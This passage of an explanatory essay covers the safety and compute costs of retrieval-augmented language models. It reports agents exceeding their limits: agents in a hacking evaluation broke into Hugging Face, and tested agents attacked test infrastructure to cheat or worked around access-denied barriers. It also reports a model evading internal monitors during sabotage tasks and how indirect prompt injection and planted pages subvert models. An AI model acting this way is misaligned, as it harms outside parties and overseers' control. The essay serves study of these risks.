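An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions covering 16 kinds of harm, including malware, misinformation and adult content. Each model answered each question once without documents and once with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. A safety classifier from Meta then labelled each response safe or unsafe.

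Two models also checked the paragraphs for harmful material. In 5.3% of cases, at least one of the five paragraphs contained some. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses when the prompt told the model to use only the documents. The last column is calculated from the other columns and the 5.3% figure.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
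| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 | 9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 | 9 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 | 3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 | 8 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 | 13 |
| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 | 22 |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 | 37 |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 | 39 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 | 1 |

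Eight of the eleven models became much less safe when given documents. Llama-3-8B's unsafe responses rose from 0.3% of the questions to 9.2%, and the kinds of harm it failed on rose from seven to all 16. Letting the models use their own knowledge as well as the documents made almost no difference.

Harmful paragraphs made unsafe responses far more likely, but they were too rare to explain the increase. Removing all of them would have lowered Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe responses only from 9.2% to about 7.9%. A safe model can therefore still give unsafe answers when the documents it retrieves are safe.

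An and colleagues read a sample of these responses and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, as when it turned a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Sometimes it added harmful details from its own parameters, although the prompt had told it to use only the documents. They suspect, but didn't test, that models learn in safety training to refuse harmful questions asked directly, and that summarising documents is too unlike that training to trigger a refusal. They also found that a single paragraph could change a model's behaviour, and adding more tended to make it worse.

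The three exceptions have different causes. Zephyr's developers had removed its safety training, so it had few refusals to lose. Gemma seems to have been safe only because it used documents badly. It correctly answered just 42.5% of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs, and declined to answer 22%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both the highest accuracy on those questions (77.8%) and the lowest rate of unsafe responses with documents, so skill at using documents doesn't have to weaken refusals.

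The list of harms includes the unauthorised practice of law, so some legal answers count as unsafe. A law firm's assistant for paralegals could score badly on this category for answering the questions it was built to answer. An and colleagues accept that such answers may be fine when the collection consists of statutes.

### Why a relevant page weakens refusals

Later experiments on other models found the same effect and narrowed down its cause. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared a model alone, the same model with documents attached to every request, and the same model deciding for itself whether to search. On 313 harmful requests, Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful answers 14% of the time alone, 51% with documents always attached and 27% when it decided for itself. For the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, the rates were 9%, 17% and 8%. Letting the model decide probably helps because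 it can refuse before reading any documents.

Training a model to be better at searching can undo some of that benefit. When Zhan and colleagues trained the 7B model only to answer factual questions correctly, its harmful answers rose from 27% to 36%. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) found that models trained to search still refuse most harmful requests, but that a small prompt to search can make them issue a series of harmful queries.

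In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) varied the retrieved page. They gave eight open models 320 harmful requests and scored each response from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score rose from 1.80 without a page to 2.66 when the prompt told the model to open a page on the topic and answer from it.

Even pages that warned against the harmful act raised the score to 2.25. In one case, an evacuation page for fire wardens led a model to write a detailed bomb threat that it had refused to write without the page. Unrelated pages did not raise the score, which averaged 1.72. The instruction to open a page was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the difference.

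Nawal and colleagues think that a relevant page activates what the model already knows about the topic. This fits their finding that the harmful details in an answer were often absent from the page. It also makes the problem hard to filter out, because a page has to be relevant to be useful. The average score fell from 2.66 to 2.44 when the model fetched the page before it received the harmful request, perhaps because it had not yet started on the task.

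The effect was much smaller in most of the commercial models tested. Pages with warnings raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, though Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose by 0.61. Those models are now old. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when it can take actions, but that comparison doesn't measure how search affects either model.

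Filtering documents and queries did little to reduce harmful answers in experiments by Zhan and colleagues. Removing unsafe documents cut the trained 7B model's rate of harmful answers from 36% to 35%, and blocking unsafe queries cut it to 31%. Safety training worked far better, cutting the rate to 0.2% while the model's accuracy on trivia questions stayed at 55%. For this training, they mixed about 12,000 harmful requests into 79,000 factual questions and rewarded the model for safe queries as well as for safe, helpful answers. The same method was weaker on a 3B model, whose rate fell from 64% to 15%. Developers do this training once, so it adds no compute to each answer.

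### Retrieving examples of refusals

A system can also retrieve examples of how to respond instead of facts. Halloran (2026), in *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, calls this method RAG-Pref. When a request arrives, the system looks up similar examples of responses to follow and to avoid, and puts both in the prompt.

Halloran tested whether retrieval helps models refuse friendly-sounding requests to misuse a computer's files, such as asking to look through system logs for passwords. These requests contain none of the alarming words that usually lead a model to refuse. Llama 3.1 8B refused 35% of them without training or retrieval, 43% after training on a set of examples, and 95% when it retrieved examples from the same set. The smallest of the five models, with one billion parameters, improved only from 15% to 28%. Training and retrieval together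 brought it to 58%.

RAG-Pref needs much less compute to prepare than training does, but more to answer each request. For a 14-billion-parameter model, training took 13.3 hours, while preparing the examples for retrieval took about six seconds. Answering the test requests then took 29% longer with RAG-Pref than with the trained model (1.8 hours versus 1.4), a modest increase for a refusal rate of 64% instead of 18%.

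The contrast between good and bad examples seems to matter, because ordinary RAG lowered refusals in two of the five models. Halloran also offers a proof. Let X be the request, Y the response, G the good examples and B the bad ones. The information that the examples provide about the response is

I(Y; G, B | X) = I(Y; G | X) + I(Y; B | X, G)

and the last term is above zero whenever the bad examples change the model's output. The proof establishes that bad examples have an influence, but not that the influence is towards safety. The evidence for that is the refusal rates.

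Those rates may overstate the protection, because the 115 test requests came from the same process as the stored examples. Halloran leaves tests against attackers who know the examples to future work. The test also measured only refusals of harmful requests. A model that refused every request to open a file would have scored 100%, so an operator would need to check how often the model refuses harmless ones.

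### Instructions hidden in documents

Unlike a harmful request, which comes from the user, an indirect prompt injection comes from a third party who writes something the system will later read. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe this danger for agents that handle emails, documents and code repositories. Their paper covers a public attack competition and has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and British and American government institutes.

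The attack is possible because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and the fetched page as one sequence of tokens. Only training leads the model to treat the page as information rather than as orders.

The damage an attack can do depends on what else the system can do. If the paralegal's assistant can only search and write, a hidden instruction might make it give the wrong deadline. If it can also open client files and send email, the instruction might make it send a file to the other side.

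In recent tests reported in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security, used 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scenarios cover coding, computer use and tool use, so these are not rates for search alone. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, these rates would imply about 0.6% per attempt for Astra and 2.1% for Sol, but some scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others.

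In OpenAI's own test, the failure rate against indirect attacks, which use hidden instructions, fell from 3.77% with Sol to 0.21% with Astra. OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train Astra and to run this test, so Gray Swan's result is more independent. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules. Indirect attacks succeeded against Sol about 75 times as often as direct ones, although the two sets of attacks differ. TechRepublic also notes that these rates come from OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a real breach.

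An attack's success rate also depends on the attacker's skill. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of one set of scenarios, while human testers found one in 13% of the same set. In another test from OpenAI's system card, agents doing a browsing task could find a message board full of improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke the failure, which helps explain why Sol's rate was so much higher than 3.77%.

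OpenAI has retired an older prompt injection test for search and function calls because recent models scored at or near the maximum. The attacks in that test now rarely work, but attackers can write new ones.

Reading more pages increases exposure to attacks. Suppose one web page in 10,000 carries an attack (an invented figure), and each attack succeeds at the rate in OpenAI's test. A service that reads a million pages a day would suffer about four successful attacks a day with Sol and one every five days with Astra. Reading ten pages per answer instead of one would lead to about ten times as many. A determined attacker, however, would target pages that a particular victim is likely to read.

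### Planted falsehoods

A page can also mislead a system without containing any instructions. Someone who wanted a law firm to miss a deadline could publish a page with the wrong date, and the model could retrieve the page and repeat it. Prompt injection tests don't measure this, because they check whether a model follows hidden instructions. Citation checks may miss it too, since the page supports the answer.

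Rare facts are the easiest to attack. Many pages give a federal deadline, so one false page would have little effect. A county court's local rule may appear on only one or two pages, so a single false page could easily be among the top results. Rare facts are also where retrieval removes the most errors.

A closed collection greatly reduces this risk and the risk of hidden instructions if outsiders can't add to it. Court rules maintained by the firm's librarians meet that condition, but the firm's private email archive doesn't, because anyone can send the firm an email. Restricting a live web search to official court websites has a similar benefit.

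Someone can plant falsehoods in a plain model by publishing them before its developer collects the training text. But a false page published today can affect a retrieval-based system as soon as a search engine indexes it, and a plain model only after the next round of training.

### The dispute over web access

Some AI safety researchers objected to WebGPT because they thought it unwise to train models on the live internet at all. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued in 2022 that this was among the worst directions for AI research to take. He said that training a model by reward while it browses encourages it to pursue goals in a setting where its actions can have permanent effects and are hard to supervise. He thought the larger danger was that other developers would follow OpenAI's example with more capable models.

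Jacob Hilton, who led the project, argued in his essay on truthful language models that more capable models need less access to do harm. Restrictions on access would have to be severe to make a real difference, and that would make useful research much more expensive. He preferred to find problems early, while the stakes were low, but he drew a line at training models on tasks that require them to change things in the real world.

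Paul Christiano, who had helped suggest the project, went further. He believed most of the danger comes from making models more intelligent, so he preferred a weaker model with web access to a stronger one without it. He also expected any model clever enough to be dangerous online to be dangerous offline, and feared that developers who relied on isolation would have no other safeguard if it failed. He thought that if a successor to WebGPT learned to cheat for its reward, researchers would learn a lot with almost no harm done.

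Habryka replied that isolation does not have to be perfect to be worth having, because a model with less access would find it harder to learn how the world works or how to manipulate people. He was also unconvinced that the leading companies had a better plan, and suspected that they would rely on isolation in practice.

Both sides spoke of "access", a word that covers very different abilities. Six months before WebGPT, Facebook had published a system that ran a search and added the results to the prompt. WebGPT could choose and follow links, but its commands were still for reading. Current agents can also run programs, fill in forms, send messages and buy things. Habryka's argument about permanent effects is strongest for those agents and very weak for a system that only receives passages from a fixed collection.

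### The attack on Hugging Face

The best test of these arguments is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents working on a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's system card, the incident centred on especially difficult problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI has used what it observed to study how agents with separate tasks find one another, exchange information and coordinate.

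This supports Habryka's worry about agents that pursue a goal where their actions affect other people. Because the victim was an outside company, it also counts against Christiano's expectation that early failures would do almost no harm. But the incident also exposed vulnerabilities in how OpenAI ran its training and evaluations, which fits Christiano's warning about relying on containment. OpenAI responded with stricter controls, which seems justified, but the incident is also a reason not to rely on them alone.

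Researchers learned from the failure, as Christiano expected. OpenAI says, based on later tests, that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the agents in the evaluation had weaker safeguards than its customers' agents did. OpenAI has since added stronger safeguards and built new tests of whether agents stay within their limits.

In one of these tests, described in OpenAI's system card, agents faced extremely hard hacking problems and could cheat by attacking part of the test's own infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without production safeguards, did so in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI warns that a result of zero on two planted targets doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. In a test of low-stakes office tasks, when Astra met a barrier such as an access-denied error, it still tried to get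 around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

None of this is evidence against retrieval itself. The agents were at Hugging Face because of a hacking evaluation, and a system that looks up court rules in a closed library could not do anything similar. Operators have more reason for caution each time they give a search system another way to act.

Asking the user before important actions is one precaution that uses very little compute, though it takes up the user's time. OpenAI placed models in simulated workplaces with email, browsing and sales software, and gave them deliberately confusing tasks. The model Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as disclosing data or making an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of cases without instructions on when to stop and ask for approval, and in 8.0% with them. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

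### The compute for monitoring

OpenAI now has software check for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use Astra with tools. It says this monitoring comes at "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. If web search counts as a tool here, as it usually does, some of that compute should count towards the total for an answer that uses retrieval.

The earlier example of ten searches on Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 23 cents with caching. A monitor that read the whole record once would process about 20,500 tokens, adding an estimated 2 cents (9%) at Claude Haiku 4.5's price, or 8 cents (36%) if it had to be as capable as Opus 5.5. A monitor that checked the record after every step, so that it could stop the agent in time, would cost more unless it reused its earlier reading. Having the agent reason for longer before it acts is another possible defence that uses compute.

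This spending doesn't guarantee detection. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests where it told the model to hide.

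An operator can avoid much of this overhead by limiting what the model does. If ordinary software runs one search over a closed collection and the model only writes the answer, the model has no tools to misuse and takes no actions that need monitoring. This design is enough to answer the paralegal's question about Rule 12.

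## Other ways to spend the same compute

Even one search over a closed collection takes money that an operator could spend on something else. A fair test of retrieval therefore gives its rivals the same budget. On Claude Opus 5.5, a web search and five passages add 1.8 cents to the cost of answering the paralegal's question. At the same list prices, 1.8 cents would buy any one of these:

| What 1.8 cents buys | Errors it can fix |
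|---|---|
| A web search and five passages | Missing or outdated facts, if the search finds them |
| 900 tokens of reasoning | Mistakes in combining or applying facts the model knows |
| Two more answers, for a vote | Slips that vary from one attempt to the next |
| The same answer from GPT-6.2 Astra, with a cent left over | Facts that the cheaper model didn't store |
| 4,500 more tokens of a document already at hand | Details that a short passage leaves out |
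| Nine checks of a claim against a passage | Claims that the passage doesn't support |

### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and can use each step in the next. This helps when the model knows the facts but has to combine them. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested models without search on questions such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. GPT-5 got 15% of these right with almost no reasoning and 65% with about 675 tokens of reasoning. On SimpleQA, where most questions ask for one fact, about 480 tokens raised its accuracy from 20% to 41%. Those tokens would cost about a cent on Opus 5.5, so a little reasoning is good value.

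Zhao and colleagues had 14 models reason at increasing length on three sets of questions, and for most of them accuracy didn't consistently improve. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote over eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. False answers often became more common. GPT-5 mini's rate of false answers on SimpleQA rose by more than 15 points as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens, and the rate for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, rose by 25 points.

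Ninety-five percent of gpt-oss-20b's new false answers were to questions it had declined when it reasoned less. In one case it started with "maybe in 2005", made up supporting details, and ended "fairly sure" of the wrong year. Two of the 14 models gave fewer false answers when they reasoned for longer, but mainly because they declined more questions.

A proof explains why reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, p̂ the trained model, T everything it writes while working, and R its final answer. I(A; R | c) measures how much information the final answer carries about the correct one. Because the model writes T without any outside source,

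I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

Reasoning can lose information about the answer but can't add any. If there are m equally likely answers, it follows that

error rate ≥ 1 − (I(A; p̂ | c) + log 2) / log m

where abstentions count as errors. For a birthday the model knows nothing about, I is zero and m is 365, so it must fail at least 88% of the time however long it reasons. (Blind guessing would fail 99.7% of the time, so the bound is loose.) A county court's deadline is easier to guess than a birthday, because 14 or 30 days is likelier than 17, but the model still can't work out which one the court chose.

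Search avoids this limit by bringing in outside information. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions that take a lot of research to answer. Without search, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the rate of false answers by over 10 percentage points. With search, extra compute raised accuracy from 41% to 53% and cut false answers from 17% to 8%. On questions like these, an operator would do better to add a search tool before paying for more reasoning.

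### Several answers and a vote

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and take the most common answer. If it gives the correct answer, "21 days", 90% of the time, the chance that at least two of three answers are right is 97%. For such a short answer, always choosing the most likely token would work as well without the extra compute. Voting is more useful when each answer follows a long calculation that can go wrong in different places.

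The proof also applies to voting, because all the votes come from the same model. If the model's most likely answer is wrong, more votes make that answer more likely to win. Zhao and colleagues sampled up to 15 answers per question from five models, and accuracy hardly changed for most of them. The biggest gain on SimpleQA was 4 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Voting reduced false answers in all five models, by 8 points in GPT-5 mini. On SimpleQA, 74% of the errors that voting avoided became abstentions and the rest became correct answers. Voting is an expensive way to get a model to abstain, since fifteen plain answers to the paralegal's question would cost 12.6 cents on Opus 5.5, nearly five times the price of one answer with a web search.

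Disagreement between the answers can also show when a search is needed, as DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday would have done.

### A larger model or a whole document

A larger model usually stores more facts and reasons better. A plain answer from GPT-6.2 Astra costs 1.7 cents, slightly more than the 1.4 cents for Claude Haiku 4.5 with a web search. The larger model is probably the better choice for applying a familiar legal rule, while the smaller model with search is probably better for finding a county court's local rule. Neither can supply private facts from the firm's files.

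A small model given well-chosen passages can outperform a larger one. *LIR³AG* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied questions that require combining facts from several documents. It used a language model to discard irrelevant passages and arrange the rest in the order in which the reasoning uses them. An 8-billion-parameter model that didn't reason at length then did better than a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model using ordinary RAG. It also wrote 98% fewer tokens and took 59% less time on average. The model that sorts the passages also uses compute, so the total saving depends on its size.

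Chen and colleagues also examined how a reasoning model used its passages on 500 questions. In 39% of its answers, the model compared the passages with its own knowledge or filled gaps from memory, usually because the passages were irrelevant. This could make the reasoning long, so using more compute to improve the search may reduce the compute needed for reasoning.

Instead of searching for passages, a firm can put a whole document in the prompt. This avoids missing the right passage in a search, as long as the document contains the answer. If the firm's rule book is 100,000 tokens long, reading it costs 40 cents per question on Opus 5.5. With caching, the first question costs about 50 cents and each later one within five minutes costs about 2 cents, plus the usual 0.8 cents for the question and answer. For a steady stream of questions, that is close to the price of a web search. Using the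 whole document is a poor choice for a firm that asks two questions a day, and it won't work for an archive too large for the prompt.

### Reasoning as a defence against attacks

Extra reasoning can also help a model resist manipulation. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI with the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. They let the models reason for longer but didn't train them against the attacks.

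In the test closest to retrieval, the model received a question and a web page that contained the answer, along with planted instructions to reply "COMPROMISED". With enough reasoning, the attacks' success rate fell to zero in most settings. The attackers didn't change the facts on the page, so this isn't evidence that reasoning protects against planted falsehoods.

Forty human testers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed 11 attempts on average for each success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, and about 23 at the highest. But an automated attacker that could reword harmful requests to sound innocent succeeded within a few attempts at every level. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguity, since the requested information often has legitimate uses.

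Later studies found that the benefit depends on the setting. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* One, QwQ-32B, ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and 75% with 16,000. Those 16,000 tokens would cost 32 cents on Opus 5.5, 12 times the price of a web-searched answer. Longer reasoning again did little to protect against harmful requests.

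It made things worse when Wu and colleagues judged only what the models wrote while reasoning, whatever their final answers. By that measure, one model's success rate at resisting planted instructions fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. Their explanation is that every extra token is another chance to write something harmful. If each token carries at least a risk p, then over L tokens

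chance of harmful text ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is one in 10,000, the chance rises from 1% after 100 tokens to 80% after 16,000. This matters for agentic search because the model can use tools while it is still reasoning, so a planted instruction could lead to an action before the model gives its final answer.

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, found that reasoning did little to protect models with no resistance to attacks that use altered images. It helped much more after developers had trained the models on such attacks. They note that in OpenAI's own test with altered images, the largest amount of reasoning cut the attacks' success rate only from 46% to 39%.

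A plain model needs no defence against planted web pages, so any reasoning spent on this counts as a cost of retrieval.

### Whether retrieval has to cost more

These comparisons mostly hold the model fixed, but retrieval may also let a developer use a smaller one. A plain 70-billion-parameter model needs about 70 trillion operations to answer the paralegal's question, while an 8-billion-parameter model that reads five passages needs about 40 trillion. The passages make the model process five times as many tokens, so retrieval saves compute if the smaller model is less than a fifth of the size and no less accurate.

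In 2021, DeepMind reported that its retrieval model RETRO matched GPT-3 on the Pile, a test of how well a model predicts text, with 25 times fewer parameters. But a database of similar passages can improve text prediction without making the model better at other tasks. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023) compared RETRO with GPT-style models of the same size. RETRO did much better on tasks that depend on knowledge and about equally well on the others. A RETRO model with a twenty-fifth of GPT-3's parameters would therefore probably not match GPT-3 on tasks that don't depend on stored facts.

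Shao and colleagues (2024) then searched a collection of more than a trillion tokens. According to *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, they found that retrieval can change the best way to divide a training budget. With 250 tokens per passage and 768 two-byte numbers to represent each passage, the index for a trillion tokens would fill about 6 terabytes before compression, while the Wikipedia index described earlier took up 14 gigabytes.

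A much smaller collection may provide most of the benefit. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* trained models with up to 3 billion parameters and fitted their results with

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C (N/10⁹)^−δ ((D/N)/10)^−ζ log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

L measures how poorly the model predicts correct answers, and P is the value of L without retrieval. N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and R the number of tokens in the collection. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Because of the logarithm, each token added to the collection helps less than the one before. In the median case, a collection with one token per parameter gave the models 91% of the largest gain observed. These collections held at most 20 billion tokens, so the result doesn't rule out further gains from a trillion.

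Retrieval kept 72–92% of its benefit even when the collection held only documents from the model's own training. Much of the benefit therefore came from text that the model had already seen but couldn't fully recall. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) also used the same text for training and retrieval and, as its title suggests, treats retrieval as a way to get more from the compute spent on training.

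Indexing a token can take a different amount of compute from training on it, so comparing equal numbers of tokens doesn't compare equal compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or 18 billion per token for the largest model in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. Indexing the collection with an encoder of 8 billion parameters took about 16 billion operations per token. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, indexing a token took about 90 times as much compute as training on it. A smaller encoder would reduce the compute for indexing, and sharing one index among many models would divide it between them.

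### Searching only when necessary

Retrieval also costs less if the system searches only when it expects to need documents. Let x be the extra cost of a search, q the share of questions that trigger one, and g the cost of deciding. Selective retrieval is cheaper than always searching when

g < (1 − q)x

If a web search adds 1.8 cents and 30% of questions trigger one, deciding when to search saves money only if the decision costs less than 1.26 cents per question. Asking the model for two more full answers to see whether they agree would cost 1.68 cents, so searching every time would be cheaper. A small classifier or a fixed rule costs almost nothing. The extra answers could be worth paying for if they might avoid a ten-search investigation that costs 23 cents.

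The decision about which questions get passages also has to be accurate. *Budget-Constrained Online Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Al-Maliki, Gharaibeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making this choice when money is limited. The method scored about 52% higher than random choice on a measure that multiplies the number of questions given passages by the passages' average relevance. This is weak evidence of better answers, because a passage can be highly relevant to a question the model would have answered correctly anyway.

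### Correcting only flagged errors

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, July 2026) tested four models on 528 prompts about chemical compounds and crystals, measuring both accuracy and cost. Each model first answered from memory. Software then extracted checkable claims, such as a molecular formula, and compared them with scientific databases. If a claim did not match, the software gave the model the correct value and asked it to answer again.

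The table compares this with other methods. Formation energy is the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. The error rates cover only answers with a value that the software could read.

| Method | Model calls per prompt | Cost of all model calls | Wrong formulas | Wrong formation energies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1 | $26 | 22% | 31% |
| Model criticises its own draft | 3 | $79 | 21–23% | 38% |
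| Correction on a flag | 1.75 | $46 | 4% | 24% |
| Best of eight answers | 8 | $212 | over 4% | 21% |
| Database lookup for every prompt | 1 | about $26 | 0.2% | 34% |

For formulas, correcting flagged answers worked clearly better than best-of-eight and used less than a quarter of the compute. Best-of-eight did slightly better on formation energies. Polat and colleagues think this is because the right energy had often appeared in the models' training data, so some attempts produced it, while no number of attempts could produce a formula the models had never learned. Self-criticism used three times as much compute as a plain answer and made the energies worse. A more elaborate version, in which the model wrote and answered its own checking questions, took four calls and didn't help either.

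Looking up every compound before answering (last row of the table) almost eliminated wrong formulas and needed only one model call, which makes the case for selective correction less clear. But this approach failed on energies because the lookup found usable data for only 23% of the materials, and the models declined to answer more than half the time.

Polat and colleagues emphasise that their method needs 3.2 times fewer retrievals for formulas than looking up every prompt. That figure counts only the times the system gave the model a reference value, but the checker also consulted a database or reference table for 59% of the claims it could check. Selective correction therefore gave the model less reference text to read, though that text was short here, and used more compute on model calls. It would save more if the reference material were long and the check didn't require a lookup.

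### Searching too much and too little

How well the correction works depends mostly on finding the errors. Polat and colleagues express the error rate after correction as

e₁ = e₀(1 − dr) + (1 − e₀)fb

where e₀ is the error rate before correction, d the share of wrong claims that the checker flags, and r the share of those that the model then fixes. The second term covers harm: f is the share of correct claims flagged by mistake, and b the share of those that the model then gets wrong. For formulas, d was 82% and r was 97%, which predicts 4.5% errors if false flags do no harm. The actual rate was 4%.

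For formation energies, the checker flagged only 19% of the wrong values, so the system usually didn't look up the right one when it needed to. One model, Qwen3-235B, got 59% of its energies wrong, and the checker caught none of these errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half its formulas wrong and hardly improved, because it wrote them with subscript characters that the checker couldn't read.

Making the checker more sensitive didn't solve this. When Polat and colleagues also flagged answers that varied between attempts, they caught about 94% of the wrong energies where the software could read the values, but they flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct ones too. The extra flags didn't include a reference value, and accuracy didn't improve.

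The study also contains evidence of too much checking. GPT-5.5 got only 1% of formulas wrong, leaving almost nothing to correct. On 35 physical constants, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both scored 100% without help, and correction lowered their scores to 94% and 97%, respectively. Those drops could be chance, but Polat and colleagues traced them to an outdated convention in the reference data. On a separate set of calculation tasks, 203 of the 205 flags they audited were irrelevant to the final answer.

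Rarity may be a better guide to when to search. Of the 98 wrong formulas in the plain answers, 96 were for compounds in the two rarest of four groups. A system that looked up only those compounds could have corrected nearly all the errors without querying the model first. A law firm could similarly have its system always search for a county court's local rules but answer from memory when someone asks what a complaint is.

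## Who pays for the compute and who bears the errors

A law firm that runs its own assistant pays for the searches and also bears the loss if a wrong answer makes it miss a deadline, so it has good reason to search the right amount. Most people use an assistant that an outside company runs. That company often pays for the searches, but most of the loss from a wrong answer falls on the user or on a person the answer is about.

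### Why a provider might search too little or too much

Suppose a search costs x and lowers the chance of a wrong answer by Δ. A wrong answer causes a total loss of L, and the provider bears a share b of it, for example through cancelled subscriptions or damages. For everyone taken together, the search is worth its cost when

ΔL > x

but for the provider it is worth its cost only when

bΔL > x

Suppose a web search adds 1.8 cents to the cost of an answer, as in the paralegal's example, and prevents 5 errors in every 100 answers. If each error would cost people $10, searching prevents an average loss of 50 cents per answer. A provider that bears 2% of that loss saves only 1 cent, which is less than the search costs. It would have to bear more than 3.6% of the loss for searching to save it money.

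The loss figures are invented, and a provider's own cost is probably below the list price. Competition also raises b, because people leave an assistant that keeps misleading them, but only if they notice the errors.

The provider's incentive can reverse when someone else pays for the search. Developers who build on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models pay a fee per search, and the model often determines how many searches to run, so the provider earns more when the model searches more. This incentive is not evidence that any provider has acted on it.

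Ding and colleagues found that even random citations raised readers' trust. A provider might therefore win users who overvalue citations by adding sources that don't make its answers more accurate.

The websites that supply the text also bear some of the cost of retrieval. Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone*, sued Google because its AI-generated summaries drew readers away from their sites. They argued that Google would pay for their work in a competitive market. A federal judge dismissed both antitrust suits on 30 September 2026, although he had some sympathy for publishers in this position, according to The Business Times' *Google wins dismissal of Chegg, Penske Media lawsuits over AI overviews*. A provider tends to use more source material when it doesn't have to pay for it.

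### What is known about search defaults

ChatGPT and Claude offer web search to free users as well as subscribers. Google's AI Overviews summarise search results even for people who didn't ask for a summary.

No one seems to have published figures on how often these assistants search for free users compared with paying ones, or how many pages they read for each. Free users might get fewer searches because no subscription covers the added cost, but this is only an inference. The opposite is also plausible. At the list prices used earlier, a small model with a web search costs less per answer than a large model without one, so a provider might give free users a weaker model that searches more.

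### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused the refund. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, which included C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

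Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal answered that a chatbot is part of the company's website, like any other page. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right policy elsewhere on the site, because customers have no reason to think one part of a website is more accurate than another.

Retrieval might well have prevented this error, since the correct policy was on the page that the chatbot linked to. But Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place weeks before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may have followed a fixed script. In that case, correcting the script would have required no extra compute per answer. The link didn't help Moffatt, who relied on the chatbot's answer.

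The case took 15 months from the first flight to the award. If one misled customer in 100 pursues a claim that far, the airline pays an average of about C$8 in awards for each error that costs a customer C$650. In the formula above, b is then just over 1%, before counting the airline's losses in staff time and reputation.

### Invented citations in court

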